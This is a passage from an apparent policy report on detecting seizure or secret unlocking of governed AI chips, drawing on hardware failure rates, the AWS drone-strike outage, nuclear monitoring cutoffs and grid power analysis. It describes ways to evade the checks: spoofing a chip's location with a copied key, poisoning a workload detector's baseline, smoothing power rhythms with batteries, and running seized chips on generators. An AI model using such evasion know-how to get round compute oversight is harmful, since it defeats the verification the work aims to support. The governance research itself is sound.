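Broken hardware stays offline longer. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many failures needing vendor repair. If that rate applied to chips and repairs took two weeks, between about 500 and 1,200 of the 50,000 chips would be offline at any time. The 20 sample chips in the government's laboratory would be hard to notice among them. Even taking another 100 chips every month would raise the apparent failure rate by only 0.2 percentage points. But a raid that took 10,000 chips offline at once would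 be far outside the normal range.

Failures also tend to be concentrated in particular machines. Over 73 days, three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a training job, partly because those three were slow. A keyholder with access to such records might not be suspicious if one of the three stopped sending signals. A government that also knew the records could start with the servers already known to be unreliable.

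A failed network switch can make a whole rack of servers go silent at once. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites Alibaba's finding that 0.051 percent of the switches connecting its racks crash or suffer a critical error each month. At that rate, a site with 1,000 of those switches would lose one about every two months. Alibaba connects each server to two switches so that the server stays online if one fails. If a governed site did the same, switch failures would silence whole racks less often, so an unexplained silence from a whole rack would be more suspicious.

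Applying one site's failure rate to another is risky. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 chips. Scaling up their own rate from the 32,000-chip job would give one about every 50 minutes, and Lablup cites another estimate of one every 30 minutes. Keyholders would probably need some months of records from each site to know what was unusual there.

The operator usually knows far more about the chips than the keyholders do. Meta's engineers collect data from every chip every 5 to 20 seconds, and when they deliberately caused about 1,500 faults, their software identified the faulty server 97.8 percent of the time. An agreement could require operators to share such diagnoses, which would explain most harmless interruptions in the chips' signals within minutes. After a raid, though, the government would control the diagnoses as well.

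### Tamper alarms, location checks, power logs and cameras

In the flexible design, outsiders learn of a tamper alarm only when they next ask for an attestation and the chip, having lost its private key, cannot provide one. That takes at most a day with daily requests, but could take three months if the only regular contact is a quarterly firmware update. Petrie and colleagues also allow several AI chips to share one enclosure, in which case a single faulty sensor would leave all of them unable to provide attestations. If sensors misfired on one chip in 1,000 each year (an invented rate), a site with 50,000 separately enclosed chips would have about one false alarm a week.

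Ansari argues that governed hardware should aim to be tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, so that interference leaves traces even if nothing can prevent it. The approach follows nuclear inspection, which also relies on catching cheating after it has begun. Tamper evidence works best against secret unlocking at a site that inspectors still visit. After an open seizure, broken seals are of little use because inspectors can no longer get in to check them.

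In a location check, a fast reply limits how far away the chip can be, but a slow one proves much less, since network congestion and detours also cause delays. Aarne and Petrie suggest that keyholders could refuse to renew licenses for chips that are not where their owners registered them. Keyholders who did this after a single slow reply would shut down innocent owners' chips, so they would have to repeat the check first.

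The location check also depends on the chip's private key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. A government could move the chip to a secret site and leave a small computer with the copied key in its old place to answer on time. Scher and Thiergart therefore think physical inspection, in which visitors count the chips and install cameras, could start immediately, while location checks probably need better chip security first.

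The power-off logs that Aarne and Petrie propose would reveal a problem later than any of these signals. If inspectors examined every chip once a year, they would find a suspicious gap six months after it happened, on average. If they examined only a sample, they might never see the chip in question. The logs would be most useful at sites that are cut off from the internet for security reasons, where keyholders receive no daily heartbeats. At connected sites, the same gap would already have shown up as missed heartbeats.

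Cameras could give the earliest warning of a raid. Aarne and Petrie propose that a trusted party install tamper-resistant cameras, placed so that the pictures reveal nothing about the computing. The live feed would show people removing or opening machines. If the raiders cut it, whoever was watching would know within seconds, but not why it had gone dark. A camera with its own battery and a separate connection, perhaps by satellite, would keep working through an ordinary power cut, so an outage would be harder to blame on one. But a government in control of the building could still cover the lens, as nuclear inspectors have learned from losing cameras of their own, and the watchers would then know only that something had happened.

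### When cloud customers lose service

Customers of a seized data center could notice before any keyholder did, because their programs would stop. The best-documented example of how quickly such an outage becomes public comes from the war in Iran. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which studies data-center reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies.

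AWS kept a public log of the disruption, and companies that depend on its services posted their own notices. The times below are measured from the first strike in the Emirates, which AWS put at about 12:30 UTC. In another log entry, AWS reported that the site lost power at about 12:00, which would make every interval half an hour longer.

| Time (UTC) | After the strike | What became public |
|---|---|---|
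| March 1, 12:51 | 21 minutes | AWS says it is investigating problems in the region |
| March 1, 13:19 | 49 minutes | AWS reports a "localized power issue" in one zone |
| March 1, 14:02 | 1 hour 32 minutes | Red Hat, a software company, warns its own customers |
| March 1, 14:23 | 1 hour 53 minutes | Alkira, a networking company, does the same |
| March 1, 17:41 | 5 hours 11 minutes | AWS says that objects struck the data center and started a fire |
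| March 3, 00:19 | 35 hours 49 minutes | AWS says that drones struck its facilities |
| September 15 | 198 days | AWS says it cannot restore data held only in that zone |

AWS defines a zone as one or more data centers with a power supply separate from the rest of the region. The customers' notices, Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) and Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), came later than AWS's own and linked to its status page. They show that the outage affected users, but neither company gave independent evidence of the cause.

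Outsiders therefore learned within half an hour that something was wrong, but had to wait a day and a half for the owner to name the cause. In between, AWS would neither confirm nor deny to journalists that the incident was connected to the Iranian strikes then hitting the country, according to Reuters' *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026). AWS then acknowledged for the first time that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

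Even 36 hours is short compared with a 30-day delay window. But AWS had strong reasons to tell customers to move their work elsewhere, and the Emirates had no reason to hide an attack by another country. A government that had sent its own soldiers into a data center could order the operator to say as little as possible. The first hour's report of a "localized power issue" was accurate, since firefighters had shut off the electricity, but an operator under orders could post the same words and leave them up for weeks.

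Public information also quickly became scarce. On March 3, about 52 hours after the strike, AWS said it would send further updates directly to affected customers. It next updated its public log on April 30, saying that the region could not reliably support customers and that repairs would take several months. In September, Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region was also effectively offline. A government that had seized a site could similarly blame months of missed renewals on repairs.

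How many customers would notice depends on what the site does. AWS's region in the Emirates served many businesses, some of which had customers of their own to warn. A data center that trains models for a single AI company has one customer, and if that company belongs to the host country, the government can tell it to keep quiet. The government could also keep quiet about an outage of chips it already uses for its own work, and the public might never learn of it.

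## What happened when states cut off nuclear monitoring

No site full of governed chips has ever stopped reporting, so there is no record of how outsiders would react. The nearest precedents are cases where states cut off nuclear monitoring. North Korea cut seals and disabled cameras at its Yongbyon reactor complex in December 2002. Four Russian stations in the worldwide network that detects nuclear tests stopped sending data after an explosion in August 2019. Iran has not let inspectors back into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025.

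The table gives the main dates in these cases, with days counted from the first loss of monitoring. For Iran, the count starts with the bombing, although some access had ended years earlier.

| | Yongbyon | Russian stations | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring stops | December 21, 2002 | August 10, 2019 | June 13, 2025 |
| Monitoring body knows | Same day | Almost at once | Same day |
| Public knows | December 22 (1 day) | August 18 (8 days) | By July 2, when Iran suspends cooperation by law (19 days) |
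| Meaning agreed | IAEA board declares further non-compliance on February 12, 2003 (53 days) | Disputed: network fault or deliberate cut | Still disputed on November 19, 2026 (524 days) |
| Consequence | First nuclear test, October 9, 2006 (1,388 days) | No nuclear test to hide; readings on a missile accident withheld or delayed | Near-weapons-grade uranium still unaccounted for |

### Continuity of knowledge

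Nuclear inspectors use the term continuity of knowledge for an unbroken record of what has happened to material since they last measured it. They might analyze a batch of plutonium once, seal the container and point a camera at it. They can rely on that measurement while the seal is intact and the recording has no gaps, but after a gap they no longer know whether the same material is still in the container.

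Turning the cameras back on does not show what happened while they were off. The IAEA told its board in *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) that restoring continuity of knowledge at Yongbyon would require new measurements of the material as well as working seals and cameras.

Some gaps in monitoring can never be filled. In May 1994, North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor so hastily that inspectors could no longer work out the fuel's history, which they needed to determine whether the country had diverted plutonium in earlier years. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency estimated in 2000 that it would need three to four years to check North Korea's original declaration of its nuclear material. It never managed to complete that check.

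### North Korea, 2002

Yongbyon was about as easy to notice as a case could be. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea had frozen its small reactor there and the plant that could extract plutonium from the spent fuel. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site continuously to monitor the freeze. The deal broke down in the fall of 2002, after the United States said North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment program and after the consortium supplying the country with fuel oil suspended deliveries.

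North Korea then gave nine days' notice. On December 12, it wrote to the IAEA that it was lifting the freeze to generate electricity, asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras, and warned that it would otherwise act alone. It later complained that the agency had not responded, according to the Southeast Missourian's *N. Korea moves to restart its nuke program*. But the agency's own account lists replies on December 12 and 14, both asking for expert talks and for the equipment to stay in place.

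On December 21, 2002, inspectors at the site told the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that North Korea had cut most of the seals at the reactor. The agency's fact sheet gives December 22 as the start of the seal cutting. On December 22, North Korea cut the seals and disabled the cameras at the pond holding about 8,000 spent fuel rods, and the IAEA (2002) announced it that day. The rods contained enough plutonium to greatly concern the agency. By December 24, North Korea had done the same at the fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants.

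The inspectors remained useful after the cameras stopped working. On December 26, the agency reported that North Korea had moved about 1,000 fresh fuel rods to the reactor, according to PBS's *North Korea Moves Fuel to Reopened Reactor* (2002). Two inspectors were still in the country. North Korea ordered them out the next day, and the agency arranged for them to leave on December 31. The last inspectors to leave brought home the metal seals that North Korea had cut. The seals were evidence of tampering, but by then they only confirmed what North Korea had announced in advance.

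Other governments were much slower to respond than the IAEA was to report. The IAEA's board passed a resolution on January 6, 2003, 16 days after North Korea removed the first seals. The board sent the matter to the UN Security Council after 53 days, and the Council expressed "concern" after 109 days. The Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test.

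Part of the difficulty was that losing the cameras did not prove North Korea was making a bomb. The agency could report on December 30 that it was no longer able to verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material, but North Korea could still claim that it only wanted electricity. The reactor was nominally a power plant, so restarting it was consistent with either purpose.

### Russia, 2019

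On August 8, 2019, an explosion near Nyonoksa, a village by a military test site on the White Sea, killed at least five people, according to RFE/RL. American experts suspected that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) receives data from stations in Russia that sample the air for radioactive particles. Host countries operate these stations, according to The Fiji Times. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) noted that Russia's Defense Ministry both operated the Russian stations and conducted the missile test.

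The two stations nearest the explosion, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on August 10. *Russian Nuclear Monitoring Stations Went Silent After Missile Blast* (Gordon, 2019) reports that the CTBTO contacted them immediately. Two more stations, Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped on August 13. The public learned of the first two on August 18, when Lassina Zerbo, the CTBTO's head, confirmed the gap and wrote on Twitter that the organization was addressing "technical problems" with the operators. Zerbo added that all data were available to member states, so other governments could probably have seen the gap before the public.

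Russian officials blamed communication and network problems, but the timing made that hard to believe. The Moscow Times (2019) reported that Dubna and Kirov went offline just before radioactive particles were likely to reach them, according to a simulation Zerbo published. Daryl Kimball, an American arms-control advocate, thought Russia probably wanted to hide technical details of the missile's propulsion system.

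*The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, a 2019 guest post on the specialist blog Arms Control Wonk, asked whether several stations might fail at the same time by coincidence. That seems unlikely. If each station broke down on one random day a year (an invented rate), two particular stations would break down on the same day about once in 365 years. But, as with missed heartbeats, a single fault in a shared network could silence several stations together, and so could an order from the ministry.

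The other two stations make the pattern harder to interpret. Zerbo's simulation showed the plume reaching Zalesovo, but The Moscow Times pointed out that Bilibino, in far eastern Siberia, was outside the mapped area. Bilibino's missing data fits a network fault better than an attempt to hide the plume, though the ministry might also have switched off more stations than it needed to.

On August 20, CTBTO officials said that two of the four stations were working again, but did not comment on the other two. Restarting a station does not by itself recover the readings from the missing days. Anne Pellegrino, a researcher at the James Martin Center in California, told DW that the stations had probably kept recording without passing on their results. If so, Russia could have examined the data before sending them.

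Other evidence gave outsiders a better idea of what had exploded. On August 26, 16 days after the first stations went silent, a researcher at the University of Vienna noted in a running log (2019) that fission isotopes pointed to a reactor accident. The isotopes could not show whether anyone had switched off the stations on purpose.

The stakes were also lower than they would be for seized chips. Russia had acknowledged the accident, and nobody concluded that it had tested a nuclear weapon, so other governments had little reason to force Russia to answer questions about four air samplers.

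### Iran, 2021 to 2026

Iran cut back monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in stages. In February 2021, it stopped applying an agreement that gave inspectors broader access, stopped providing early design information for new facilities, and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. In June 2022, it also removed IAEA cameras. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, dated June 4, 2026, shows that the agency still could not say how many centrifuges Iran had, more than five years after losing access to the workshops.

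The larger break came in June 2025. On June 12, the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, so the agency stopped its inspections. By the end of the month, it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for safety. On July 2, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. A September agreement on resuming inspections lasted until November 20, when Iran declared it terminated.

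Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. It had verified 432.9 kilograms and estimated the rest partly from operating records. After the attacks, it could not say how much uranium Iran still had, what form it was in or where it was. By November 2025, the agency was telling member states that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the material at the affected sites and that a check was "long overdue", according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. The agency's guidelines normally call for checking such material every month.

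Satellite images helped only a little. In early 2026, commercial images showed regular vehicle traffic around a tunnel entrance at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran answered that attackers had struck them. The images gave the agency good reason to look inside but could not show what the vehicles carried.

New American and Israeli attacks on February 28, 2026 interrupted inspections again. In early June, inspectors visited the undamaged Bushehr power plant with Iran's cooperation, but they had no access to any declared nuclear facility in the following reporting period, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

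In its latest report, from November 13, 2026, the IAEA still did not know the exact location of Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant or whether it contained nuclear material, 17 months after Iran had declared it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). At the board meeting the following week, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that the past quarter's only inspections had been at Bushehr, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Four Western governments told the same meeting that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half.

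Iran does not deny keeping inspectors out, but it disputes who is to blame. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report from the Iranian state media outlet Press TV. The Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical reason still prevented inspections. The bombing did make the first inspections impossible, but by late 2026 it could not explain why Iran had not even told the agency where the Isfahan plant was.

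The board was slow to act even on the violation it had found before the bombing. The agency's statute required the board to report the June 2025 finding to the Security Council. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) says the board held off at one meeting after another to give Iran time to cooperate. It did not vote to report Iran until September 9, 2026, 454 days after the finding. The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

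Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence what Iran has done without monitoring. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged that the 60 percent uranium had probably survived the June 2025 strikes, while Iranian officials said the country was no longer enriching. Grossi has warned that the stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs, but has also said this does not mean Iran has one.

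### What carries over to chips

In all three cases, the monitoring body knew within about a day that something was wrong. Keyholders receiving daily heartbeats could expect to find out about as quickly. The public disclosure came after one day at Yongbyon, where inspectors had watched the seals come off, and after eight days in Russia, where the CTBTO had only a gap in its data and needed the operator's cooperation. An agreement could shorten that delay by requiring every missed heartbeat to be published automatically. But if each of 1,000 sites had a 1 percent chance of an innocent miss each day, as in the earlier heartbeat example, there would be about ten notices a day, and one from a seized site would be easy to overlook.

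Each government also had an explanation that outsiders could not immediately disprove. A government that had seized a data center could blame a network fault, as Russia did. It could also cite danger to inspectors, as Iran did after its sites were attacked, and keep them away for months. That explanation would be especially convincing after a real attack, such as the drone strikes on AWS's data centers in the Emirates.

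Keyholders could act without settling such arguments. The IAEA's seals could reveal that someone had opened a door at Yongbyon, but they could not stop North Korea from loading the reactor. Withholding licenses can stop chips from running, because chips that receive no new licenses eventually stop. An agreement could require keyholders to withhold licenses from any site that had not reported for a set number of days, whatever the cause. That rule would also punish a country whose data center had been bombed. The country might reasonably ask for an exception, but a government planning a seizure would want the same exception.

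Withholding licenses works only while the chips stay locked. After that, other governments have to respond, and they have a poor record of doing so. In the earlier illustrative case, engineers with a tested method unlock 10,000 chips in 20 days. If the official response to a seizure followed the Yongbyon timetable, the first board resolution would come four days before the chips were unlocked, and the case would reach the Security Council 33 days after.

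### Why uranium leaves more time

North Korea's first nuclear test came almost four years after it cut the seals. Politics and the state's own choices also affected that interval, so it does not show how long a bomb takes to build. But after monitoring ended, North Korea still had to separate the plutonium chemically from spent fuel, turn it into metal and build a working device around it.

The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) estimated that Iran could make its first 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for one weapon, in a week or less. It warned that the IAEA might not detect this promptly if Iran delayed inspectors. USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* said that building a warhead and fitting it to a missile would probably have taken several more months or over a year. Even if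 inspectors had missed the first week, other states might still have had months to respond.

Governed chips might not provide that second delay. They are already finished products when seized, and a government that had found a software flaw in advance might unlock them all in a day by changing their firmware. It would still need time to use the computing power for something important, such as training a new AI model, but it could already have the data and code ready. Physically unlocking the chips one by one is closer to the nuclear case.

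A gap in monitoring may also be harder to repair for chips than for uranium. If Iran let inspectors back in, they could weigh the uranium, measure its enrichment and compare the result with the 440.9 kilograms estimated before the war. A large shortfall would at least show that material was missing. Keyholders returning to a data center after 90 days might find all 50,000 chips present and working, even though the chips could have done up to 108 million chip-hours of computing in the meantime (50,000 × 90 × 24). If the government had then reinstalled the original firmware and reset the meters, the keyholders could not detect that work by counting the hardware. If it had also copied the chips' private keys, the keyholders could not rely on the resumed heartbeats either.

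## What electricity use reveals

Electricity records could help keyholders estimate how much work a site's chips had done during a 90-day gap in monitoring, because AI servers use far more power when computing than when idle. At about 1.6 kilowatts (kW) per chip, 50,000 chips working nonstop would use roughly 173 gigawatt-hours in 90 days.

The power figure per chip comes from *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), which studies how to find hidden AI chips through the power grid. An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips has a rated load of 10.2 kW but usually runs at about 80 percent of that, or roughly 1 kW per chip. Parshall adds 60 percent for cooling, though a large data center would probably need less.

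### When chips stop, leave or restart

The table applies Parshall's figure to an illustrative site with 50,000 chips and a load of 80 megawatts (MW).

| Event | Change in the site's load | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| All licenses run out | Falls from 80 MW to what idle servers draw | Lack of work, a grid fault |
| The government removes 20 sample chips | Falls by 32 kW, or 0.04 percent | Three broken servers |
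| The government removes 10,000 chips | Falls by 16 MW | Maintenance, a finished job |
| 10,000 unlocked chips start work | Rises by up to 16 MW | Licensed chips starting work |
| Coerced keyholders keep signing | None | Normal operation |
| The site switches to its own generators | Falls to near zero at the grid meter | Chips stopping work |

A licensed chip and an unlocked chip use the same power for the same work, so a site's electricity use shows that chips are running but not whether they are authorized. Keyholders would have to compare that use with their own license records. If the last license at a site expired a week ago and the site still draws 80 MW from the grid, someone has probably unlocked the chips.

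A falling load is harder to interpret, because the site may have either reduced its work or moved to backup power. In July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-center load disappeared from the eastern US grid within seconds of a transmission-line fault. *Data Center Load Reductions* (Alalem Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) shows that voltage and current at the grid connection may not reveal which has happened. In steady operation, a 20 percent drop could mean either. Fast recordings of the first moments of a drop can sometimes distinguish the two, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, now wants high-speed recorders at large computing sites. A government could run seized chips on generators while the site looked almost idle on the grid meter.

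A rise in load after the licenses have expired is the most useful signal, but it may also come late. In the earlier illustrative case, fifty teams together unlock 500 chips a day. If the government started using each chip as soon as it was unlocked, the load would grow by about 0.8 MW a day, and someone watching the meter might notice within the first week. If the government kept the chips off until it had unlocked all 10,000, the load would first rise on day 20, just as the delay window closed. Confirmation and publication would take another 12 days.

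### Finding diverted chips through the grid

Parshall's study covers undeclared sites, where diverted chips would end up. It starts with a site of 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that one proposed treaty would leave unregistered. The site would draw about 26 kW, as much as 20 typical American households. That practically rules out an ordinary home, but a business could use that much. How outsiders might find the site depends on who pays for its power.

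A site with its own meter stands out because it runs day and night. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW, so size alone leaves too many candidates. Parshall therefore also uses the load factor, which is average load divided by peak load. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5, while a site whose chips run constantly would be close to 1. Of 796 measured buildings averaging at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. Most of the measured buildings were universities or public buildings, so the national share could differ.

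Utilities find stolen power with an energy balance: they measure the power entering a feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to customers, then subtract the customers' meter readings and the expected losses in the wires. If 1,000 kW enters a feeder, customers' meters record 950 kW and the wires lose 24 kW, the missing 26 kW could be a hidden 16-chip site. This works only if the site bypasses its meter. If the meter records the site's power use, the utility subtracts that reading too and finds no discrepancy.

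Parshall tried an energy balance with meter data from the Caltech campus. At one substation meter carrying about 1 MW, ordinary equipment caused a jump of 30 to 53 kW about once a day, enough to hide a 26 kW site switching on. After Parshall subtracted the readings from the meters below, the remaining load typically fluctuated by only 3.6 to 5.3 kW, about a seventh to a fifth of a 26 kW step. But it still jumped by 19 to 24 kW about once a day, even when averaged over a minute or two, which is almost as much as a hidden site would add.

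The measurements of background load were real, but the campus had no hidden site to find. The method also detects changes better than steady loads. If a site was already running when monitoring began, its electricity use would become part of the baseline. Parshall has not tried the method on a utility's feeder, which may have more than 1,000 customer meters that report only every 15 minutes or every hour.

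### Chips behind a larger customer's meter

A factory or hospital could hide a small AI site in its own electricity use. Parshall assumes that this works if the host averages at least five times the load of the hidden site, and estimates that about 235,000 US sites could hide 16 chips in this way. Load data cannot pick out the right ones, so inspectors have to visit some at random. The number of visits they need is:

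visits = N × [1 − (1 − g)<sup>1/S</sup>] ÷ d

Here N is the number of possible hosts, S is the number that actually hide chips, g is the desired chance of finding at least one, and d is the chance that a visit to the right host succeeds. The formula holds as long as inspectors do not have to visit any host twice. For a 95 percent chance of a find within two years, Parshall's estimates are:

| Size of the secret training run (operations) | 16-chip sites needed | Visits a year if d = 1 | Visits a year if d = 0.5 |
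|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |

The US workplace-safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so most of these visit counts are manageable. The smallest run is the hardest to find because it needs so few sites. The estimates assume that electricity data would expose every site using more than a fifth of its host's power. A simple test for a 20 percent rise in monthly use missed 17 to 26 percent of simulated sites, and missing that many would roughly double the visits needed. The test also required the rise to last six months, which is as long as the longest delay window considered earlier.

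Large sites are harder to hide. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100 chips in one place could complete the largest training run in two years. They would draw 32 MW, well above the roughly 10 MW at which satellites can readily spot a data center. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States, including refineries, steel mills and semiconductor plants, use enough power to mask such a load, and inspectors could visit all of them. Utility records would show only part of these sites' power use, because about half of it comes from their own generators.

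A government that diverted 10,000 chips to one place would need to hide 16 MW of electricity use. By Parshall's rule, that would require a host site averaging 80 MW. Parshall gives no count for sites of that size, but the estimates for larger and smaller sites suggest between 50 and 1,000 possible hosts.

### Two years to find a site

Parshall aims for discovery within two years because that is about the longest a secret training run would be worth continuing under a treaty that slowed AI progress. A longer run would be outperformed by one that started later with better chips and methods. At today's rate of progress, the same calculation gives a limit of about four and a half months.

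Two years is far too slow for most of the delay windows considered here. If inspectors spread the 2,649 visits a year evenly, their chance of finding at least one of the 131 sites would be:

| Time since the sites started | Chance of a find |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 1% |
| 30 days | 11% |
| 180 days | 52% |
| 2 years | 95% |

Inspectors could search faster if they already had a reason to look. If a government split 10,000 diverted chips among 625 hosts, about 1,120 random visits would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one group, by Parshall's formula. This assumes that inspectors find the chips whenever they visit a host that has them. They could make these visits in 30 days at about 37 a day, less than half the workplace-safety agency's normal rate.

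The laboratory work before a seizure would be much harder to find this way. To have a 95 percent chance of finding one 16-chip laboratory among 235,000 possible hosts, inspectors would have to visit about 223,000 of them. At 30,000 visits a year, that would take more than seven years.

### What utilities have found

Utilities have had plenty of practice finding loads of this size while looking for electricity theft. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates from police records that the lights at each stealing site used 20 to 32 kW, which suggests 3,000 to 4,800 sites. The utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters, compared their readings with measurements from about 9,000 points on its grid, and sent crews to investigate the gaps. It credits the smart-meter program with cutting theft by more than 80 percent.

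The feeder-level energy balance accounts for only part of the drop in theft. Theft had been falling since 2012, but BC Hydro did not have the balance running until 2015. Most of the early gains came from the smart meters and from analysis of individual meters and transformers. The program also took years. Before it began, the utility caught perhaps a tenth of the sites stealing power each year.

Parshall collects many similar cases. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than about 3.8 kW, roughly a seventh of what a 16-chip site would draw. In Malaysia, smart meters helped uncover 5,133 thefts between 2021 and 2025. None of these cases includes a measured time from the first suspicious reading to a confirmed site. The closest figure comes from a Russian report that finding an illegal cryptocurrency mine usually takes several weeks to several months. At that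 speed, confirmation alone could use up a 30-day delay window.

Engineers in Dagestan, Russia, got a much faster answer by cutting the internet to two villages without warning. The load on the grid fell by 3.2 MW, equivalent to about 900 cryptocurrency mining machines. Keyholders could try something similar at a declared site by withholding licenses for a short time. If the load did not fall as the current licenses ran out, some chips would probably be running without them. The test would be quick only if licenses were short, and an innocent owner would lose computing time.

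### Recognizing training by its rhythm

Training an AI model and running a finished one (inference) use power in different patterns. In training, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, so their power use rises and falls with each step, often about once a second. Scher and Thiergart note that Meta saw swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3.1. In inference, the chips handle separate requests, so their power use is less likely to rise and fall together. If a site's licenses allow only inference, a training pattern would suggest that someone had circumvented them.

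The best measured result comes from a single chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the supply cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. Kimpson gave the detector examples only of permitted work (inference and idling) and had it flag anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if every chip at a 50,000-chip site had its own sensor and the same false alarm rate, keyholders would receive about 136,000 false alarms a day.

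An operator could also spoil the detector by secretly training a model while inspectors recorded the examples of permitted work. In one test, adding 18 five-second stretches of training to 340 stretches of permitted work made the detector miss one type of hidden training completely, and it raised no alarm that would have revealed the problem.

For a whole facility, the evidence comes from simulation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method that looks for the rhythm of training in simulated data center power readings. The method detected at least 96 percent of training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute periods without the main training run. It needed a meter that took at least two readings a second, far more often than a billing meter that reports every 15 minutes.

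Kimpson and colleagues then tried to hide the training. Varying the amount of work in each step worked best, but the method still caught 87 percent of those runs within a day. In a small test with real training, this trick required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. A government in a hurry might not want to use that much extra computing, but it could instead put a large battery between the chips and the meter to smooth out the rhythm in electricity use. The researchers suggest placing another meter on the battery or between it and the chips.

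Parshall looked for the same rhythm further out on the grid by adding recorded training jobs to real grid measurements. The rhythm was usually easy to find if the chips drew power from only one of a feeder's three wires, but it mostly disappeared if they drew evenly from all three. The detector's alarm threshold allowed about one false alarm a day per feeder, which would mean about six million a month across the roughly 200,000 feeders in the United States.

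Power readings are much weaker evidence of how much computing a site has done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured Nvidia A100 chips and calculated how much hidden work could fit within a site's expected electricity use. In the worst case, hidden work equal to 116 percent of the site's declared capacity could escape detection by a power meter. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster number format. With the strictest extra checks, including repeating the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9 percent. Under their formula, an operator can hide more computing when the site is doing more legitimate work. A site whose licenses have all expired should have no legitimate work, so a power meter would be more useful there than at a site that is still partly licensed.

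### When the government controls the meters

The main objection is that the suspected government may control the utility, the meters and the people who read them. Parshall's conclusions apply to a country looking for private offenders on its own grid, using meter readings it trusts. The utilities in British Columbia, Sacramento and Malaysia wanted to find the hidden loads. A government hiding its own chips could order its utility to withhold the readings or replace them with last month's.

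China enforced its ban on cryptocurrency mining with help from a state-owned electricity company. On June 18, 2021, authorities in Sichuan used a list from the company to order the closure of 26 suspected mining projects by June 20. A utility that helps its government in this way could also leave the government's own sites off a list.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) also point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that power monitoring needs the utility's cooperation and that a site can avoid monitoring by generating its own electricity. Even accurate records might not show whether a site is running AI chips, since a steady 10 MW load could belong to a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

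One reply is to put foreign-owned meters inside declared sites. Kimpson and colleagues assume a meter that the inspecting party installs and owns, and that would show signs of tampering. The host government could not secretly edit its readings, so it could help expose unlocking at a site that still seemed to cooperate. After an open seizure, though, soldiers could disconnect the meter, leaving outsiders with another device that sends no data. The government could also bring in power through an unmetered cable. Removing 20 sample chips would change the site's load by 0.04 percent, too little to distinguish from normal fluctuations, and the meter would not show where the chips went.

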